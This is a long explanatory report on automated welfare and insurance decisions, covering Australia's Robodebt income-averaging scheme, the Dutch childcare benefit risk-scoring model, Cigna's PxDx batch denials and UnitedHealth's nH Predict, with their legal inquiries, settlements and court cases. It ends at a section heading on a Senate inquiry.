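From 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits service Centrelink, compared tax records with benefit records and demanded repayment where they differed. As a matter of policy, it spread the earnings of hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients evenly over time. Khadija Cole suspected that Michigan's unemployment agency had done the same with her earnings over 13 weeks. The Australian programme had several official names, but Australians know it as Robodebt.

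A royal commission, a government-appointed public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme. She reported in July 2023 after hearing 115 witnesses, and her preface and overview appear in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The software could produce a false debt from a correct annual tax office figure, without anyone misreading a document, because it applied a rule that had no basis in law.

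### From a year's pay to a fortnight's

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight gets help then. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink by fortnight. Employers reported each worker's total earnings and period of employment to the Australian Taxation Office once a year. They could enter the whole financial year, July to June, for someone who had worked only part of it.

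The software compared the two records, and the department wrote to people whose figures differed, telling them to explain the difference online. If a recipient did not reply, sent nothing the department accepted, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. It recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the averaged income exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit. The department then demanded the money, routinely adding a 10 percent penalty it called a "recovery fee".

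This hypothetical example uses simpler benefit rules than the real ones. A student earns A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December. She then stops work to study and claims benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June, when she earns nothing and correctly declares no earnings. The rules ignore the first A$250 of earnings in a fortnight and reduce the benefit by 50 percent of anything above that.

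| Method | Earnings counted in each benefit fortnight | Reduction in each benefit fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$125 | A$1,625 |

Averaged over 26 fortnights, her A$13,000 is A$500 a fortnight. That is A$250 above the limit, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$125 in every fortnight on benefit. With the penalty, the department would demand A$1,787.50, although she owes nothing.

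Averaging would not have produced a debt for everyone. If the student had claimed benefit all year and declared every pay, her benefit should have fallen by A$375 in each working fortnight, or A$4,875 in total. Averaging gives a reduction of only A$3,250, so it would not have shown a debt. The false debt in the first case arises because averaging moves income from months when she had no claim into months when she did.

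Deanna Amato's case followed the same pattern. She had worked full-time for six months before studying on Austudy, a student payment. She told the Commission it was "really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year". Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, cited her evidence in The Conversation and showed that cases like hers were to be expected. Among recipients with earnings, less than 3 percent of those on youth payments and only about 5 percent of those on Austudy or Newstart, the unemployment benefit, had a stable income throughout the year. Most unemployed people and students also received payments for only part of the year.

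### The check that the department removed

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years, but it had treated a difference between them as a reason to examine the file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not settle it, the officer asked the employer for date-specific pay records, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes. In the stylised example, one reply from the employer would have shown that the student's last pay came before her first benefit payment.

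Reviewing 20,000 files a year could not deliver the savings the government wanted. Robodebt was the largest part of a 2015 budget package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and it called for 866,857 reviews covering just three past financial years. The department planned for people to deal with a website instead of its staff. It seems to have assumed that it would find similar debts in the files it had never reviewed, but the Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

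The faulty rule predated the automation, which made the problem much larger. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version, in which staff also relied on the annual figure if a person did not respond. An employee who followed that instruction carefully would have charged the student A$1,625, as the software did. After the online system came into full use in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

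The department should have stopped the launch after the pilot, in which only about 40 percent of people made contact. The Commission calculated that, at that rate, 60 percent of the planned reviews would end in a probably inaccurate debt, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

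### Old payslips and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department had to find evidence that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, it presumed a debt from a difference between two records, and recipients had to disprove it with payslips or bank statements for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but it now left the task to recipients, who had no such powers.

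Australians had declared their income, received their benefit and then heard nothing for years. Unlike Indiana's claimants, whose agency had just asked them for specific papers, they had not been told which papers to copy.

Replying to the letter could lead to a false debt. The department asked people to confirm the employer's name and the annual total, and many did so because they recognised the figure as their income. Nobody warned them that the software would then average it. Other people never saw the letter, because the department sent it to an old postal address or to an account they no longer checked on myGov, the government's online portal. Some first heard of the debt from a collector. By 27 January 2017, the department had charged averaged debts to 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

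The letters gave no telephone number for the compliance team. Department employees had deliberately left it out to make people respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so a recipient who knew that her annual income was correct had little chance of working out that the department had assigned it to the wrong months.

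The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name in the two records. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that the debts were often wrong. According to a summary of the worker's complaints, officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the Commission regarded as tacit confirmation of some of them.

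The law allowed the 10 percent penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income. The department inferred that failure from the averaged debt. In the stylised example, the student would pay A$162.50 for not declaring wages she had not earned. Michigan's software had similarly treated discrepancies as misconduct.

The department then collected the debts largely without staff. If current recipients did not arrange repayment within 28 days, the system withheld part of their benefit. The department could also order the tax office or a bank to hand over a former recipient's money, and software generated the vast majority of these orders. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She had just finished maternity leave and could not afford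 medical care for her sick daughter.

### Legal advice, tribunal rulings and the Ombudsman

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice warned that averaged debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the two responsible ministers received a minute explaining that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed it and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

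By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the scheme needed no legislation. Later that month, a Cabinet committee received a version with the assurance that "there would be no change to how income is assessed". The Commission found the assurance false and pointed out that an honest proposal would have involved asking Parliament to retrospectively rewrite the rules under which people had received their benefits.

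The department later defended averaging as a last resort for people who had not supplied better information. In 2017 a Social Services lawyer agreed, without citing any statute or case. Although nobody should be able to cancel a real debt by ignoring letters, a failure to reply is not evidence of which fortnights a person worked, and the department could still have asked the employer. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

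Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services disagreed, and its own rules required it to refer such rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed them to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case and continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people with similar debts could not easily learn that others had won.

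The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him the favourable 2017 advice but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied it but said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data. The Commission found this untrue, because the original plan would also have let people do so.

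In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system had many technical problems but that its business rules reflected the law and produced accurate debts "based on the available information". He did not address whether the law authorised averaging, or the main issue, which was whether an annual total was enough information to calculate a fortnightly entitlement. Ministers nevertheless used the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal doubts again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave them out of its 2019 report.

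### What the scheme cost

The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The department demanded thousands of dollars from people who often had little money and did not know how the debt had arisen. Some paid debts they did not owe because they could not disprove them.

Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. Kath Madgwick told SBS that her son Jarred took his own life within hours of receiving a notice that he owed A$2,000. The Commission did not give a total. It criticised both departments for failing to respond to the deaths by substantively reviewing how they raised debts.

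In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counted more than 500,000 victims. His figure may be higher partly because people who received a demand but paid nothing were not due a refund.

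These totals do not show how much people owed. Some recipients had under-declared their income, and a proper review would have found that they owed money. The government cancelled averaged debts without working out who had owed something, because it had no lawful evidence for the amounts. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds what ministers had expected the whole 2015 package to save.

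### The court cases

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The department also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported.

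The government settled the second case, Amato's, in November 2019 and agreed to a court declaration that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income data that a debt existed. Shortly before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Recipients began a class action the same day.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved the agreement in June 2021. SBS puts the settlement at A$1.8 billion, but most of that presumably consists of refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was about A$112 million in settlement payments, which group members received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

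Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and the two sides later agreed on better terms. On 23 June 2026, the court set aside part of the 2021 orders and approved the new agreement, under which the government pays another A$475 million in compensation (Federal Court of Australia, 2026). The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had put the whole package at A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. As with the original debts, people had to answer a letter about events years in the past, and anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 gets none of the compensation.

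The settlement was Australia's largest from a class action when the court approved it, but a A$750 million agreement with Toyota surpassed it in November (Neilson, *Record Toyota settlement comes with fresh warning over class action deeds*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to protect the Robodebt payments from certain deductions (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill aimed to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

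All of these cases ended in a settlement or a withdrawn debt, so the government never had to defend averaging at a full trial.

### Recommendations and corruption findings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when software makes decisions, give them a clear route to review, and publish business rules so that independent experts can examine them. A law on automated decisions is still pending. The Commission also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions, and that Parliament restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. The limit would spare people from accounting for very old income, but many Robodebt demands concerned income from within the six years.

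Robodebt's central calculation was a division, which did not require AI. The Commission warned that more sophisticated systems could do greater damage because they are faster, operate at greater scale and are harder to understand, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The New Daily (2024) reported that the NACC declined to investigate in June 2024 because it thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence. But it opened an investigation in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses, including all six people referred.

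The NACC published its findings on 11 March 2026. According to its media release (NACC 2026), two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

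The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, who later became prime minister, and the senior officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. Holmes had referred Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled. The NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading, Canberra Daily reports.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the findings. The NACC explains in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the investigation. Those admissions also suggest that the NACC was too pessimistic in 2024 about what an investigation could uncover.

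## The Netherlands: childcare benefit files selected by risk score

The Dutch tax authority kept the human review that Robodebt removed. From April 2013 to November 2019, a model selected the childcare and rent benefit applications that looked most likely to be wrong, and an employee decided each one. The authority still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, as DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reported. The model influenced whom staff checked, but an older rule determined the size of the debts, including those of parents the model had never selected.

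### Paid in advance, settled later

Childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. Parents pay the rest as their own contribution. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits office paid an advance within eight weeks of an application, before anyone could check it, and recovered any excess later.

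Parents had to estimate their income to get the advance. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, argued in a speech that this system had shifted large financial risks onto them. The amount also depended on many other details, so mistakes were more likely than with other benefits. Poorer parents received the highest benefits, so they generally faced the highest repayments.

The law had no hardship clause, a provision that lets officials depart from the rules in harsh cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused because it thought the benefits office had to work like a machine to handle so many payments, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament. Until 2011 the office's computer system was so inadequate that staff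 checked claims only after payment, sometimes five years later.

### How the model scored applications

In spring 2013 the Dutch media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Weekers, the state secretary for finance, promised more checks before payment. The benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checking, which it had to earn back by reducing incorrect payments. Its managers worked to that target until 2019. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' second inquiry, concluded that such targets encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none.

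The office trained its model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. It compared several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Training produced a scorecard with a value for each indicator, which the model used once a month to score every new application and every change to an existing one.

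An employee told the data protection authority that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff. The benefits office said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. According to the office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications and 67,000 rent applications in total. The childcare selections averaged about 325 a month.

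A new applicant with a high score had to wait for her money until an employee had finished the check. If an existing recipient with a high score had reported a change, the office kept paying the old amount during the check. Staff often asked for supporting documents.

Employees could not see which indicators had raised the score, which probably made the checks worse. An employee who knows that a nursery 80 kilometres from the family's home raised the score can ask about the distance and close the case. If she knows only that something may be wrong, she can mistake any gap in the paperwork for the explanation.

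### Citizenship and its stand-ins

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and its records confirm this for March 2016 to October 2018. The office then dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

Nationality is relevant to the benefit because a foreign parent qualifies only if she lives in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and it counted a foreign parent's nationality against her even if her right to live in the country was beyond doubt. The data protection authority ruled that the benefits office could have used less intrusive information and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority. The tax authority had assured the regulator in 2017 that it did not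 select parents for checks by nationality. In 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this answer was incorrect or incomplete.

The press often describes this finding inaccurately. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) listed dual nationality as a risk factor, but the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport only as Dutch. The office did unlawfully keep records of Dutch parents' second nationalities. It also used nationality when searching for organised fraud, and in two investigations it requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality. The regulator found this practice discriminatory too.

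Officials defended the model by saying that foreign nationality alone could never produce a high score. The finance ministry later found that the people selected differed from other recipients on many indicators, so most would probably have stayed in the top group if one indicator had changed. This suggests that citizenship alone decided selection in a minority of cases. However, one indicator could still have made the difference for people near the cut-off, and the finding doesn't address whether several indicators reflected nationality at once.

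At least one other indicator in the model was linked to citizenship. This was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own privacy assessment described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. Someone who moves to the Netherlands at 30 gets a number then, while a child born there gets one soon after birth. Researchers call this proxy discrimination, meaning that a model disadvantages a group through a feature that stands in for membership of it. Deleting the citizenship field does not solve the problem if the model can still use the stand-in. The ministry disclosed the link in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), almost two years after the regulator's report.

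The same letter to parliament compared the roughly 79,000 people whom staff had checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those checked. The comparison does not show whether these groups made more mistakes. Even if they did, a "mistake" in those years could be a missing document, so the model may have learned to find people who had trouble with paperwork. The 2024 inquiry criticised the office for using indicators without statistical relevance and for not correcting the model for bias.

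The office also used the scores outside the monthly selection. It gave them to a screening team that helped decide when to open fraud investigations, and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. In December 2021, the finance ministry told parliament that the office's fraud investigations did not use the model, which it had to correct four months later. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint work with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

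### How a small gap became a year's debt

Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, the office could reduce a whole year's benefit to zero and demand all of it back if an employee found a gap in the childcare file, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay their full contribution. Parents had usually already spent the money on childcare.

An example in the Staatscourant (2019), the government gazette, shows the effect. A nursery bills a parent €10,000 for the year. She receives €9,000 in benefit and should pay the other €1,000 herself, but pays only €500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the tax authority the full €9,000. Under the proportional rule that replaced it, her benefit is still 90 percent of what she paid, but that is now €8,550 on €9,500, so she has to repay €450.

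The law did not clearly require the benefits office to cancel a parent's whole benefit. In 2009 the office asked the government's lawyer whether it could do so when a parent had paid no contribution. He advised it to assess each case individually and saw room for a proportional award, though he thought the strict approach was also defensible. The office regarded these parents as fraudsters and chose the strict approach. It later applied the same approach to administrative gaps.

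Several politicians had doubts about full recovery but did not stop it. Weekers at first wanted parents in one case to pay only the missing contribution. After the court upheld full recovery in December 2012, his officials told him that the law left no alternative, and he gave in. In 2014 tax officials proposed recovering only the unpaid contribution, but officials at the social affairs ministry did not want to change the rule, and nobody put a concrete proposal to the minister.

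The office also applied the rule to groups. When investigators suspected a nursery or childminding agency of fraud, staff could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it and check them extremely strictly. Officials assumed that 80 percent of such parents were at fault but had no figures to support this. In the case known as CAF 11, the office continued this treatment even after investigators had concluded that the childcare provider had not committed fraud.

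### Debt as proof of intent

A parent who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority set a monthly amount she could afford and, after two years, stopped actively collecting the rest. But it refused such a plan if it thought the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €375 a month for a debt of €9,000. If she fell behind, the tax authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and other bodies could refuse to help her with her debts.

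The office gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, often because parents had reported too late that their child no longer went to childcare. In 2020 the government examined a sample of the labels and judged 94 percent unjustified by its current standards. This figure includes labels for which staff had recorded no proper reason or given the parents no adequate explanation, so it does not prove that 94 percent of the parents had acted in good faith.

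In some periods, owing more than a certain amount was enough to get the label. A February 2016 memo proposed applying it without any check to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The 2020 committee could not establish what happened to the proposal. Michigan's software had treated mismatched records as a sign of intent. The Dutch office treated large debts the same way, even though its own all-or-nothing rule had inflated them. The poorest families received the largest benefits, so they were also the most likely to lose the affordable payment plan.

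### The court that upheld the rule

The Council of State's judges approved all-or-nothing recovery in 2011 and held to that position for eight years. Their chairman, van Ettekoven, later attributed this to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. The judges had believed the law was mandatory and left them no room to consider whether a repayment was out of proportion to the mistake.

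The 2020 committee disagreed, having found nothing in the bill or the parliamentary debates to show that lawmakers had deliberately chosen an all-or-nothing rule. The committee has the stronger case, because the judges abandoned the rule on 23 October 2019 without waiting for a new law. In one of two rulings that day, annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), they reversed their earlier case law and required the tax authority to weigh the parents' interests. But lawmakers share the blame, because they rejected the hardship clause, and Van Nispen criticised them for leaving the meaning of a key article unclear.

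Two weeks before the rulings, the government had decided to drop the rule, and proportional recovery took effect on 25 December 2019. In a review of its own judgments, the Council of State (Raad van State) admitted that its judges could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, criticised the judges for apparently never noticing that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality.

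Until 2019, an appeal was therefore of little use to a parent whose file really did have a small gap, because once the judges confirmed the gap, the rule decided the outcome. Dana, the invented claimant, could win an appeal if an agency had misread her payslip, but a Dutch parent who admitted owing her nursery €500 had no argument that the court would accept.

### Separating the model's harm from the rule's

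The benefits office published its study of the model's consequences in December 2024. Staff who had never handled the model's cases examined 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half by other methods, and two professors reviewed the design and results. The study found no sign that employees had treated people more harshly when the model had selected them.

This finding is limited because the researchers sampled equal numbers of files in which staff had stopped, cut, kept or raised the benefit. They could therefore compare how staff had handled the cases, but not how often each method led to a cut. They also did not reassess whether any decision was right. The comparison files came from people the office had chosen for checks, and most recipients faced no such check. For the rent benefit, the office conceded that its comparison group was unsuitable.

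Parents who missed a letter often got no reminder, although the law required staff to send one before they stopped a benefit. Among the childcare files selected by the model, 221 parents had not fully answered a request for information, and staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, staff sent 14 reminders for 197 parents. For some types of case, the office stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder.

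The model's selection did have one longer-lasting effect. After checking a childcare file, staff could mark the parent for manual checks of every later application or change. They did so in 39 percent of the files the model selected and 31 percent of the others, though they rarely asked for new evidence afterwards.

Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the applications that the model selected. This rate does not prove that the model was good at finding errors, because under the all-or-nothing approach a trivial gap could lead to a large cut, and there is no group of randomly chosen applications for comparison. People objected in only about 3,700 of the nearly 93,000 cases.

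With a proportional rule from the start, a parent who was €500 short would have owed hundreds of euros instead of thousands. Because of the model, foreign, single and poorer applicants would still have faced more checks and delayed payments, and their scores would still have spread to other teams. Without the model, the office would have chosen files in other ways, as it did when it targeted high benefits or whole nurseries, and the parents it chose would still have lost the full year's benefit. Most of the financial ruin therefore came from the rule and the intent label, while the model made the selection of parents exposed to them unfair.

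About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected have since been officially recognized as victims of the scandal. That number includes people who would have come under scrutiny anyway and leaves out those who suffered only a delay or discrimination, so it does not measure the model's harm.

### The inquiries and compensation

The 2020 committee did not investigate the risk profiles, which were outside its remit. It held the tax authority, lawmakers and judges responsible for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By then the government had pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021).

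NL Times (2021) reported in October that only 546 parents had said they were satisfied with the €30,000 compensation. Statistics Netherlands had just found that the authorities had removed more than 1,100 children from the care of affected parents, though this figure alone does not show how many removals resulted from the debts. At the end of 2024, a dedicated agency was still compensating parents, and the government had not decided whether people should receive anything simply because the model had selected them.

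The 2024 inquiry went further than the first and found that the state had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used data to fight fraud. It also warned that the underlying patterns persisted. Its recommendations included creating a right to personal contact with officials, making the government legally accountable for discrimination, and abolishing the whole system of advance payments.

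### How agencies choose files now

The Dutch benefits office has permanently retired the model but says it cannot check every application by hand. At the end of 2024 it was testing a new selection model for the rent benefit and preparing an assessment of the model's effect on human rights. Staff must review every application that such a model selects. The office has also deleted every mark for manual checking that was more than a year old.

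In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions reviews claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, if it considers them at risk of being incorrect. It has run a limited live test of a model for choosing which claims to review. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as race or disability.

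The British department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The Dutch tax authority could have given much the same answer about its monthly selection. Its model sent applications to ordinary reviewers, who passed only a handful of the 2,400 sampled files to fraud teams but could themselves take away a year's benefit. The British department did not explain in its reply how it decides which claims are at risk, and it gave no rates by protected characteristic. The Dutch finance ministry did not publish its comparison of the people selected until April 2022, more than two years after the model's last monthly run.

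## Health insurers: bulk denials, predicted lengths of stay and AI review before treatment

The Dutch model chose which files to check, but an employee then opened each one. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system that let its doctors refuse a claim without opening the patient's file. Two other US cases also involve software used in decisions not to pay for care. UnitedHealth and Humana used a program that predicts how long a patient will need care. In January 2026, contractors in six states began using AI to review treatment requests for Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people.

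### Claims, prior authorisation and medical necessity

A claim is a request for payment that a doctor or hospital sends to an insurer, usually after treating the patient, and a claim denial is the insurer's refusal to pay. Under prior authorisation, the doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment, so a refusal can prevent the care as well as the payment.

Insurers refuse some claims for administrative reasons, such as an expired policy, and others because they judge that the treatment was not medically necessary. This roughly means that a patient in that condition did not need it under accepted medical standards and the insurer's coverage policy. Software can check an expiry date from a single data field, but necessity depends on facts that a claim form mostly leaves out. The form has codes for the procedure and diagnosis, while the reasons for the treatment are in the visit notes,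 test results, scans and history of earlier treatments.

Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, often called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, who investigated Cigna for the news organisation ProPublica, that these doctors should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

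Suppose Dana, the invented claimant, has broken two bones in minor falls, and her doctor orders a vitamin D test. Her insurer covers the test only for people at risk of bone disease, but the clinic enters the code for "fatigue", which she also mentioned. Based on the test and diagnosis codes alone, a reviewer would have reason to refuse the claim. Reading the visit notes would give the reviewer grounds to pay it, or at least to call the clinic and ask for a corrected code.

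### Cigna: refusals signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a business rule that compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim. It does not require machine learning. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna listed the diagnoses it accepted as a reason for them. If the diagnosis on a claim was not on the list, the software put the claim in a batch for refusal, and a medical director signed the batch.

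Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The average is the time spent on batches divided by the number of claims in them, so it is equivalent to signing 50 refusals in a minute, which is too little time to read the patients' notes.

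Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, got a bill for a vitamin D test after Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary. His case shows that PxDx could refuse a justified test, but nobody has published a check of how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Some must have been correct, because the claim had a wrong code or the patient did not need the test.

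Cigna said it created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings, according to a ProPublica follow-up article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. It also said that it used technology to check the coding of common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The review did follow treatment for the test in question, although a patient who has just paid for one test may decline the next. Speed is a reason to approve claims automatically, but Cigna could have paid every matching claim at once and still had a doctor open the records behind the mismatches.

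Doctors who reviewed cases individually were also short of time. Cigna allotted four minutes for a prior authorisation request and two to five minutes for most drug requests, according to internal dashboards from early 2022. Debby Day, a former medical director there, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the work properly in four minutes.

#### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Members of Cigna health plans sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

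Judge Dale Drozd later ruled partly in Cigna's favour, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He found that some claims under the federal law on employee benefits were filed too late. He also accepted a Cigna doctor's evidence that PxDx had not refused the insurance claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, so they had no standing to sue over it. Presumably their refusal letters did not identify the system behind the decision, which would explain why they sued over PxDx.

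The judge let other plaintiffs continue. They rely largely on the wording of their plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna can answer that a medical director did sign the denials, so the court may have to decide whether signing a batch of them counts as making that decision. The case had not reached trial by August 2026, when the two sides asked to extend deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

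### nH Predict: a forecast allegedly used as a limit

Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and need post-acute care, such as weeks of therapy in a nursing facility. Medicare can cover up to 100 days there for each spell of illness if the patient still needs skilled care. About half of the people on Medicare have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. Each extra day in a nursing facility therefore costs the insurer money.

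naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed nH Predict. The software takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and compares them with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how much care the new patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end. Families and nursing facilities can use the estimate to plan, for instance by arranging help at home.

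Gene Lokken's estate and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the estimate to decide when to stop paying, overriding the patients' doctors, and that it told employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the following year.

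UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the software is a guide for care teams and families, and that doctors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. Patients filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023 against Humana, which also used nH Predict. Humana says it keeps a human in the loop. No court has found that either insurer used the forecast as a limit.

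If the allegation is true, making the forecast more accurate would not solve the problem. Suppose the software correctly predicts that half of all patients like Lokken will be ready to leave within 17 days. An insurer that stops paying for all of them on day 17 cuts off the other half too early, even if it has read every record correctly. Only a patient's current notes can show whether he needs longer. The failure would be a wrong rule, as with Robodebt, which assumed that each person's income in a given fortnight matched their average.

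#### What the Senate found

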